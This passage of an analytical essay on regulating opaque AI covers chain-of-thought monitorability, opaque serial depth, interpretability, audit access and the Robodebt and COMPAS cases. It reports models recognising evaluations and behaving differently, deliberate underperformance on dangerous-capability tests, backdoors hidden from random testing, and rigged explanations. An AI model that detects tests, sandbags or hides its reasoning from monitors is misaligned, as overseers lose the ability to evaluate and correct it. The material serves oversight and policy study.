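In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect the decline to continue. They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture help models do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over the chain. They call measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

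### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure that requires only a model's architecture, whereas a monitorability test requires a finished model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can go through between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

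To make this exact, the three Google DeepMind researchers represent the model as a circuit of simple operations, each on one or two numbers. Many circuits give the same outputs, so they use the shallowest one of reasonable size. Its depth is the number of operations on its longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point.

Operations that can happen at the same time add only one step to the depth. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a computer can add them in pairs and keep pairing the results until it has the total after 10 rounds, so the depth is 10. The lending network with two inputs has a depth of at most 3, because it converts both inputs into penalty points in one step, adds the points in a second, and compares the total with the limit in a third.

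For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. The depths are upper bounds, because nobody can check every possible circuit for a shallower one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer under their own version of the measure:

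depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the lists of numbers passed between them, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the lists raises the depth only to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320.

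Depth is a plausible measure of opacity because it limits how much sequential work a model can do without writing it down. Computer scientists widely believe that shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, however many operations they run in parallel. If so, a shallow model would have to write down some of its work to solve such a problem. But depth only limits how much work a model could hide, and a shallower model working well below its limit may still hide more than a deeper one does.

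#### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models don't have to write down their steps. In a method called COCONUT, the model feeds the list of numbers from its top layer, called a hidden vector, straight back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. Unlike tokens, hidden vectors have no dictionary in which a reader can look them up.

If the 60-layer model took 1,000 such steps before answering, its opaque depth would be about 1,000 × 5,160, or 5.16 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source chain-of-thought model with an opaque depth above 17,000. Looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times before choosing a token, fall in between. Two loops through 60 layers give about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. A model that stores hidden vectors in a permanent memory and keeps building on them has no fixed limit.

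A scale based on depth would rank models that reason in hidden vectors as far more opaque than ordinary ones, and a regulator could apply it before anyone paid to train the models. But the regulator would first have to decide what counts as readable, and that decision can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over as many as 48 rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated that its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand the intermediate drafts and the numbers that pass between rounds. If they can't, the depth is roughly proportional to the number of rounds and could be nearly 50 times as large. However, the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

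Sheffield and colleagues use a rule that makes such questions easier to settle before training. They count tokens as readable if the model learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if developers haven't since added new kinds of output or made the model treat its tokens as a code for something else. But the depth would stay the same even if later training turned the chain of thought into gibberish, because the tokens started out as language.

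Depth estimates also depend on who calculates them and how. Engels and colleagues give the comparable Gemma 4 model a depth of 21,235, which is above the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues report as the maximum for open-source models. The two groups use different rules for building the circuit, and may have put different amounts of effort into finding a shallow one. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Gemma 3 automatically, they got results about 28 percent higher than by hand. Sheffield and colleagues also say that their measure makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look too deep, because it includes long series of steps that involve very little computation. A legal limit on depth would have to specify the method for calculating it in detail.

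Depth doesn't fully explain Astra's fall in monitorability either. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't use this to calculate Astra's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which might have contributed to the fall in monitorability. OpenAI is fairly confident that architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought, and is still investigating what did.

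### Asking developers what they understand

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) requiring developers to show that they understand their models. He worried that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever someone tested it. More behavioural tests wouldn't solve that problem, so he wanted to evaluate the developer's understanding as well, without prescribing how the developer should get it.

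Models seem to notice tests. According to Exame, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real sessions OpenAI examined with Codex, its coding tool. A model that writes this won't necessarily behave differently, but testers can't assume it will behave the same way in use.

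A regulator could apply Hubinger's idea by giving a model's developer the same kind of prediction test as a bank's validators. The test would cover unusual situations and include a comparison group that knows only the model's published description. The regulator could use it to compare any two language models, whatever their architecture.

A developer can predict a model's behaviour without understanding the model. The developer might run last year's model on the same situations and submit the results as predictions. That would work well until the new model differed from the old one in some important way, which is when the regulator would most need the developer to understand it. The regulator would have to ask the developer to explain the model's behaviour as well as predict it, and explaining it requires tools for examining the model's internals.

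In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for something like a brain scan that could reveal whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. His goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he describes a race between this research and the growing power of the models. He notes that opacity also limits AI's commercial use, because it can keep AI out of decisions such as mortgages, where the law requires an explanation.

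Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks the research is worth doing but doubts it will be reliable enough on its own. The tools make errors, and researchers can't tell how much the tools miss. If a tool accounted for 90 percent of what a model was doing and showed no deception, there could still be deception in the other 10 percent. Nanda would use interpretability as one layer of defence, along with monitoring and tests of behaviour.

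This objection matters less for ranking models than for guaranteeing that one is safe. A regulator could use an unreliable tool to compare two models if it missed about the same amount in both. But she has no way of knowing whether it did, and the tool might work much better on the architecture that researchers have studied longest.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that language models contain a set of internal representations that they can put into words. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each internal state affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Researchers can use it to see which concepts a model is ready to express, whether or not it goes on to express them.

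In the loan applicant's case, the lens might show that the branch manager's wishes were active in the model while its chain of thought discussed only her credit history. A monitor would then have evidence that the written reasoning was incomplete. But Gurnee and colleagues also argue that most of a model's processing is automatic and lies outside this set. If the note about the manager influenced the decision through that processing, the lens might show nothing. The lens also doesn't measure how much of a model remains unexplained, so a regulator couldn't yet use it to say that one model is more opaque than another.

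Better tools of this kind could also change the ranking by architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that people might learn to translate hidden vectors into words. If the translations were reliable, the vectors would count as readable points, and the opaque depth of a model that used them could fall from millions to thousands without any change to the model.

### Whether any rule uses these measures

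No law appears to require a minimum monitorability score or to limit opaque serial depth. The AI Act's threshold for the largest models is based on training computation, which doesn't measure how readable a model's reasoning is. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a safeguard, but sets no minimum score.

Companies' own commitments go a little further. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one warning level for models that might undermine human control if nobody monitored their reasoning, and a higher one for models that might do so despite monitoring. It left safeguards for the higher level to further research. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models will behave well in unfamiliar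 situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability tools offer similar insight. A developer could follow this advice and still choose an architecture that reasons in hidden vectors if it were more capable, because other things would then not be equal.

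If a rule tied duties to one of these measures, the choice of measure would determine which models it covered. Suppose a regulator required approval before training any model more than twice as deep as GPT-4. If Pachocki's statement is correct, Astra would not need approval, but a model that took 1,000 steps in hidden vectors would. Suppose instead that a new model needed approval whenever it was less monitorable than its predecessor. Astra would need approval if the monitor read its chain of thought, but not if the monitor read only its actions.

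Depth could determine which designs need early review, and monitorability tests could then determine how closely to supervise the finished model. The tests would catch a shallow model like Astra only after training, when the developer had already spent the money and had a strong reason to dispute the result.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for disclosure instead of a limit. Companies would report the depth of all their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Outside experts would verify the depth figures and check the evidence about monitorability, for instance every six months. They could verify depth by interviewing employees instead of seeing the architecture, as long as employees could also report false claims to them.

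A participant in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in hidden vectors) also prefers disclosure to a required score, expecting a score to lead to gaming and unproductive disputes. Disclosure would at least let outsiders compare models by the same method, which they can't do with Astra's depth, but each company would still decide how much opacity was too much.

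## Does more scrutiny make up for opacity?

Disclosure, prior approval and stricter validation are worthwhile only if they help reviewers find more faults. Grading oversight by opacity assumes that people catch more mistakes in a model they can read, and that reviewers who examine an unreadable model more closely can catch most of the mistakes they would otherwise miss.

### Do people catch more mistakes in a readable model?

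*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people priced flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its formula.

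People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They would have done better to follow it, because it was more accurate than they were.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the researchers also included a flat that the model badly overpriced. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of the model's $1.5 million price. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked out the error. Yet people who saw it corrected the price less than people who didn't. Those shown the two-feature formula priced the flat at $1.48 million on average.

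| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction, by about 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Less correction, by about 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction | Less correction, by about 0.37 |
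| 4, with warning | 403 | A message said the flat was unusual | No clear difference |

The effect sizes, calculated from the paper's test statistics, are modest. If one person who had seen the formula and one who hadn't were picked at random, the one who had seen it would have stayed closer to the wrong price about 55 percent of the time in experiment 1 and about 60 percent in experiment 2. If the formula made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

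Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat. That would explain why the gap disappeared when people looked at the flat first or got a warning. A loan officer checking an application against a table of points could similarly miss that a 19-year-old applicant has a 20-year credit history. Neither remedy takes much effort or requires a readable model. Whether it used a scorecard or a neural network, a lender could have its officers write down their own view first and could warn them about unusual applicants.

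#### Users and reviewers

The participants were laypeople paid between $1 and $2.50 to price flats, and the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. A bank's validators have more time and training. But training isn't a complete answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites a study in which data scientists overtrusted and misused interpretability tools, including SHAP and a tool that builds models that are readable by design.

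The best evidence that reading a model helps reviewers comes from how the researchers set up their test. They needed flats that the model would misprice, and they designed them by looking at the formula and seeing how much bathrooms added to the predicted price. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped them find a flaw in the model, even though it hindered people who were trying to price a flat.

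This changes the earlier invented comparison, in which reviewers caught 80 percent of the transparent model's 2,000 errors and 30 percent of the opaque model's 1,500. Suppose those reviewers are validators who check the models before they go into use, and the staff who then use them catch 10 percent of the transparent model's remaining errors and 20 percent of the opaque model's.

- Transparent: 2,000 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 360 errors get through.
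- Opaque: 1,500 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 840 errors get through.

The transparent model still does better, even though its users are worse at spotting mistakes. For the opaque model to match it, validators would have to catch 70 percent of its errors instead of 30. Whether they could depends on the kind of extra review they do.

### More tests from the outside

Reviewers can always run the model and look at its outputs. This is called black-box access, and the term describes what the reviewer is allowed to see, not the kind of model. For example, critics of COMPAS had only black-box access to what may have been a fairly simple equation.

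*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests give concrete evidence about the system under review, they work for any method, and auditors can repeat them as often as they like.

Repeating the tests helps find common faults. If a model fails on a share p of cases, a reviewer needs about 3/p random tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is about 3,000 tests for a fault that affects 1 applicant in 1,000, and about 3 million for one that affects 1 in a million. A bank that tested the model on 100,000 past applications would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the rarer fault.

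More tests of the same kind don't help when the test data contain the same mistake as the training data. For example, one model rated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia, and testing it on a hundred times as many records from the same hospitals would only have made people more confident in it.

Random tests are also unlikely to find a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden. Suppose a dishonest developer trains a lending network to approve any application for exactly £7,413.29. If no past applicant asked for that amount, the bank could test every application it has ever received without finding the backdoor. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list backdoors among the failures that such testing does not reliably detect. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's output on those cases without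 fixing the underlying flaw.

### Access to the model and its history

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have two further kinds of access when they need to be thorough. White-box access lets them see the model's weights and internal activity and train the model further. The other kind, which they call outside-the-box access, covers the records of how the developers built the model and how people use it, including the training data, the code and internal test results.

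#### Looking inside

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. A reviewer can calculate how a small change to each input would affect the output, then change the inputs in whichever direction brings the model closer to a failure. For a network with 300 inputs, one pass backwards through the network calculates all 300 effects. With black-box access, she would have to change one input at a time and run the model about 301 times to estimate those effects, then repeat the process for the next step.

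She can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has abilities that its developers tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. Someone who only asked the original model questions could have missed this.

A third technique is to check what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Asking it many questions could reveal tailoring but could never rule it out. It would be better evidence against tailoring if a separate program, trained on the chatbot's internal activity, couldn't tell whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative.

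A regulator could use the same check on the insurer that removed night driving from its network's inputs. If a program could still work out from the network's internal activity who drives at night, the insurer would have more to explain. But the network might represent night driving without using it to set prices. And if the program failed, that would not show the information was absent, because a better program might find it.

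None of this makes a neural network readable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that researchers have not yet scaled up a thorough analysis of how a network works.

#### Looking at the records

The development records may be the best addition for a very opaque model, because reviewers can use them however hard the model is to read. A reviewer who asked where the pneumonia data came from, and how the hospitals had treated patients with asthma, could have found that mistake without opening the model. Casper and colleagues also mention auditors who found hateful material and child abuse imagery in widely used training datasets. Those auditors examined the data, so it didn't matter how hard the resulting models were to interpret.

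Casper and colleagues survey techniques and don't measure how many faults auditors find with each kind of access. Many of their examples come from image and language models, where small changes to an input can cause strange failures. White-box access may help less with a lending network that has ten inputs, because a reviewer can already test it quite thoroughly from outside. Casper and colleagues also point out that some black-box attacks on language models do nearly as well as white-box ones, and that the two find different kinds of failure, so an audit should use both.

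Giving auditors more access is risky because they might leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's servers or work at its offices, as nuclear inspectors visit plants. The law can also limit access. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the AI Act lets companies use trade secrets to block or delay disclosure with little proof. A regulator who orders a deeper review of opaque systems may therefore need a legal right of access for the order to have much effect.

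### More explanations

A regulator could more easily appear stricter by demanding more explanations. It could require a neural network's owner to attach SHAP rankings to every decision, write a longer report on how the model works, and build a simple model that imitates the network.

These additions may not help a reviewer much. Tran cites evidence that different tools can give contradictory accounts of which features mattered for the same output. If SHAP attributes an applicant's rejection to her credit use and another tool attributes it to her short history, a third tool might agree with one of them, but all three could be wrong. Casper and colleagues add that many methods for telling people what they could have done differently fail to identify which inputs cause the output.

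A simple imitation can also mislead when it agrees with the original model in most cases. Suppose a network refuses 2,000 of 20,000 applicants, and a short decision tree agrees with it in 95 percent of cases. The 1,000 disagreements could all involve refused applicants, in which case the tree would have approved half of the people whose refusals it is supposed to explain.

A dishonest company can also rig the explanations, as Casper and colleagues note. Some explanation tools alter an applicant's record many times and track how the output changes. Many of the altered records are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year mortgage history. The company could train its model to recognise such records and apply a harmless rule to them, while still applying an illegal rule to real applicants. The regulator would then get thousands of consistent but false explanations.

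Babic and colleagues worry that explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. That worry would then apply to the regulator too. More explanations would make the problem worse, because each would seem to confirm the others.

Explanations are more useful as leads that a reviewer can follow up. Tran describes image models that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the picture. If a tool highlighted the snow, a reviewer could put the same husky on grass and run the model again. The reviewer can test a lender's reasons the same way. If 500 refusal letters cite high credit use, she can lower the credit use in each record to an ordinary level and count how many refusals become approvals. Some applicants may have had a second problem that was enough for a refusal on its own, so she should also change all the stated factors together. If most of the applicants are still refused,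 the letters don't give the reasons that mattered.

This kind of scrutiny tests whether the explanations are true instead of producing more of them. Doing more of it is useful, since checking 5,000 letters gives a more precise answer than checking 500.

### When disclosure stops helping

Access and explanations both rest on the assumption that a reviewer who learns more about a system can oversee it better. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this holds for only some kinds of opacity. It examines six arrangements, in rough order of how far the AI system's abilities exceed those of its overseers, and finds a different kind of opacity in each.

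| Kind of opacity | Rost's case | Source of the problem | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Sentencing tools such as COMPAS | A company keeps a simple method secret | Yes |
| Complexity | The FDA's oversight of more than 1,250 AI devices | Reviewers have too much to get through | Partly |
| Regulatory | The EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical rules | Partly |
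| Epistemic | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not an AI system's abilities | No |
| Adversarial | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | The system detects a test and changes its behaviour | No |
| Self-referential | AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | A company sets the standards, runs the tests and judges the results | No |

Rost expects disclosure to fail once the party under review adapts to it, regardless of that party's raw capability. He thinks a very powerful climate model should remain governable through disclosure because it doesn't react to its overseers, while a less capable system that does react might not. He is not entirely consistent about epistemic opacity. In the text he groups it with the kinds that better information can help, but in his table he writes that disclosure doesn't cure it.

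Adversarial opacity is the hardest kind of opacity to make up for with more testing. It is close to Hubinger's worry about models that behave well only when someone tests them. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 at telling records of tests from records of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The paper also cites work showing that people can prompt or train models to do badly on purpose on tests of dangerous abilities. Rost says that even an evaluator with the weights and training logs may be unable to predict what such a model will do in use.

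#### How far the six cases go

Rost presents his pattern as a hypothesis. He rated each arrangement on six questions, such as whether outsiders can hold it to account and whether anyone can correct or stop the system. He devised the questions himself and was the only rater. Leaving out nuclear inspection, which is only an analogy, he gave three poor ratings to sentencing, one to the FDA, three to the AI Act, four to the UK institute and six to the voluntary commitments.

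The FDA does better than sentencing even though it deals with more complex systems, so capability alone doesn't explain the poor ratings. Rost credits the FDA's legal powers and long experience. The most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions, so he can't tell which of the two lowers the ratings. He says ranking the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well. Without the voluntary commitments, the numbers are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show no clear trend.

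Canada's hiring pilot may be a counterexample. The Treasury Board Secretariat rated its own project on its own form, and the project avoided an outside review as a result. This looks much like self-referential opacity, even though the project used nothing more advanced than software for scoring interviews. Rost says such a case would count against his ordering.

Even if the ordering is wrong, the distinctions help in deciding what extra scrutiny should consist of. Disclosure is enough for a secret formula, but a regulator with a backlog needs more staff. If a company judges its own work, someone else has to do the judging, whether the company uses a scorecard or a language model.

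Rost also observes that regulators can use some powers without understanding a system, such as ordering a company to switch it off. The FDA lets makers of AI devices agree in advance which changes they may make without a new review, so it can keep control of a device that changes after approval. Rost warns that a system able to game its overseers could also game limits like these.

### Approval without understanding

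Konrad and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should have to understand how a model works before approving its use. They accept that evidence about how it works should inform the decision, but they call it the "open-box fallacy" to treat that evidence as decisive.

They argue that such evidence is about the model, while approval should be about a particular use. In an experiment they cite, consultants using an AI system did better work on many tasks than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on one task beyond the system's abilities. They also argue that society already licenses people whose minds nobody can inspect. A hospital needs a surgeon's exam results and record, not a theory of her brain, and someone needs the power to stop her from operating.

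Their alternative is a list of six requirements for each use of a system:

- The approval covers a defined use, and the system stays within it.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named organisation is responsible.
- People affected can get reasons and appeal.
- There are set conditions for withdrawing the system, and someone has the job of applying them.

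Each requirement scores 1 if the use meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall result is the lowest of the six scores. A lender that meets every requirement except monitoring would average 0.83, but its result is 0, and it may not use the model until it fixes the problem. Strong evidence in one area can't make up for a gap in another, as it can on Canada's form.

Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA. Only 62 of them, or 9 percent, had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release. Under their rule, a device without a monitoring plan would not be approved, however well it did in tests before sale.

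#### Objections

The AI Act, the bank rules and Canada's form don't treat evidence about how a model works as decisive, so Konrad and colleagues may be arguing against a demand that few regulators make. The Cures Act comes closer to making that demand, but medical software that fails the Act's test can still reach the market through FDA review.

One of their examples is also weaker evidence than they suggest. In a medical study, a model's internal activity identified hazards more reliably than its answers did, with a gap of 53 percentage points. They conclude that understanding a model doesn't let anyone fix it. But even if a hospital couldn't fix the model, it could use the hazard signal to decide when to hold back the model's answer and call a doctor, which would be a good reason to require inspection of the model's internal activity.

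Their list can also miss a problem with opaque models. They suggest judging the right to appeal by whether there is a documented process, how quickly it responds and what results it produces. A lender with a prompt appeals office could pass even if its letters were full of unreliable SHAP reasons. The list would work better if it also required a check on whether the reasons were true, which would take much more work for a lender with a neural network than for one with a scorecard.

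Konrad and colleagues make an exception for models that may be hiding their aims. They agree that internal evidence may be the most direct sign of hidden aims, and call it necessary where no other signal is reliable. So for a language model that can recognise tests, they and the people they criticise may ask for much the same thing.

### What to intensify

Monitoring after release is the clearest case for giving opaque models more scrutiny. Suppose a network's error rate rises from 1.5 to 3 percent because its customers have changed. A reviewer who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would need to check about 525 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. That would take her more than ten months if she checked 50 decisions a month, but about one month if she checked 500. She doesn't have to understand the network, but she does have to be able to tell which decisions were wrong.

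The same monitoring effort also catches more errors in an opaque model, because more are left to find. In the invented comparison, 840 of the opaque model's errors get through and 360 of the transparent model's. If monitoring caught half of them, it would stop 420 of the opaque model's errors and 180 of the transparent model's. A regulator with a limited number of inspectors therefore has a reason to send more of them to the opaque model, as long as its errors do as much damage as the transparent model's.

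Extra scrutiny before release is useful when it brings in new information, through controlled trials, unusual test cases that the developer hasn't seen, or access to the model's internals and training data. A bank that already tests its network on 100,000 past applications would gain more from a week examining the development records than from testing another 100,000 applications from the same branches.

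Powers to withdraw a system or limit the losses it can cause are worth strengthening when reviewers expect to miss problems. The output floor on banks' capital models is one such limit. For an insulin pump, an equivalent would be a maximum dose it can give without a nurse's approval.

Extra signatures do little to make up for opacity. If a loan officer can't tell a good refusal from a bad one, a second officer who sees the same information probably can't either, and each may assume that the other has checked. The second officer would help more if she assessed the application before seeing the network's answer.

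## What does a ranking by opacity miss, and what does it reward?

A regulator who sends more inspectors to opaque systems has fewer left for readable ones, some of which have done serious harm. Companies will also change what they build, or how they describe it, to get a better rating.

### A simple sum that raised false debts

Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on welfare. The benefit a person may receive depends on her income in each fortnight. Robodebt took her income over a longer period, often a year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit she had received, the government demanded money back.

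Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. But if she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed, each payment would have been A$400 too high, and the government would bill her for A$5,200.

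The arithmetic is correct, but as the Australian legal magazine LSJ explains, an annual figure can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which is what the law required officials to establish. The scheme in effect left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. It covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, so some people would have needed very old payslips.

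A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that under Robodebt the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The later Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. A court approved the latest settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

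Robodebt would get about the best rating an opacity scale can give. Tutt would have to call it a white box, since anyone can repeat the division by hand. A lawyer in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system", and the EU's AI Act would probably exclude it because its rules were written by hand.

Robodebt's readable method did help people find its flaw. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The argument from hidden errors depends on reviewers being able to stop a mistake from doing harm once they catch it, and Robodebt's critics couldn't do that for three years.

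### A secret that was hardly worth keeping

Eric Loomis argued that a court couldn't fairly use COMPAS in sentencing him because its formula was secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, partly because he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into his score.

Checking the entries on a COMPAS form is useful. Rudin points out that there are more than 130 of them. If each had a 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of defendants would have at least one mistake on their forms. But without the formula, Loomis couldn't tell which mistakes mattered or object to the weight it gave his age. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this, though anyone with the formula could see it.

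In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether the COMPAS formula was any better than an untrained person's guess. They recruited people online, gave them seven facts about each defendant, such as age, sex and previous convictions, and asked who would reoffend within two years. Groups of 20 people, deciding by majority, were right about 67 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right about 65 percent. A simple model that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached about 67 percent.

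Unlike judges, the people in this study learned after each answer whether they had been right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people got no feedback. This weakens the claim that untrained people predict as well as the algorithm, but not the claim that the two-feature model does.

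If an opacity scale counted secrecy, COMPAS's owner could get a lighter review by publishing its formula. If the scale counted only how technically difficult a method is to interpret, COMPAS would get a light review even though defendants couldn't see how their scores were calculated.

### Was opacity ever meant to be the only factor?

A defender of opacity scales can reply that no sensible scheme would have graded Robodebt on readability alone. Tutt wanted his agency to consider danger as well, and Canada's form gives far more points for impact and data than for the algorithm. A system that demands money from hundreds of thousands of poor people would score high on impact.

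This reply works for schemes that add up points, and for a matrix in which high stakes alone trigger strict review. It doesn't work for a gate that requires approval only for opaque systems, because then nobody has to consider the stakes of a readable one.

Even where the reply works, the regulator would catch Robodebt because of its stakes, and would have caught it just as easily without an opacity scale. The scale is more useful for choosing between systems that could do similar amounts of harm, such as two lending models.

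### Looking readable

Lighter scrutiny of interpretable models gives lenders a reason to build them, as its supporters want, but it also rewards lenders whose models only seem interpretable.

*Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, describes one way of doing this. They wrote a program that searches for a short list of rules that closely imitates a black-box model but treats groups more equally than the model does. It found such lists for models that predicted income and reoffending. Many different lists can imitate a model about equally well, so a company could choose the most flattering one and present it as an explanation without tampering with the model.

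Suppose a lender's network approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 500 of 1,000 from another. The lender finds a list of rules that would approve 600 from each. The list could disagree with the network about only 100 people in each group, and so match it 90 percent of the time for both. A reviewer who checked only how often they matched would think the lender treated the groups alike. She could avoid this mistake by counting the network's own approvals instead.

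Testing the list on new applicants may not expose it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues found that these explanations can also work for people outside the data used to make them.

#### Favourable ratings

A lender that fills in its own form can choose the answers that give a low score. In Canada, a department can get the lowest score by giving an unknown answer. A regulator could look for an unusual number of systems just below a threshold, or rate a random sample herself, but the penalty for a false rating would have to be large. If a false rating saves a lender $200,000 in review costs and she checks one lender in ten, the fine must exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable, even if she catches every false rating she checks.

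#### Splitting a system into parts

A lender could also divide an opaque system into parts that each look simple. A typical unit in a neural network works like a small scorecard with a cut-off, so the lender could list a 100-unit network as 100 scorecards and truthfully say that a reviewer can read each one.

Few regulators would be fooled by that, but real cases would be harder to judge. A bank might have 30 models for things such as income, spending and fraud, each feeding into others. The bank may have divided the system for a good reason, since separate teams can test and repair separate models, but the whole is still as hard to follow as a network. The regulator can't infer the motive from the structure. She has to rate the whole path from the application to the decision, which takes more work than rating the parts.

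### Who benefits from secrecy?

Companies often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a system if they knew how it worked, or that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* applies an argument he developed with fellow law professor Katherine Strandburg. They treat a company that makes decisions about people as an agent of the public with its own interests. The company may be protecting a good system, or hiding a cheap one whose mistakes harm other people.

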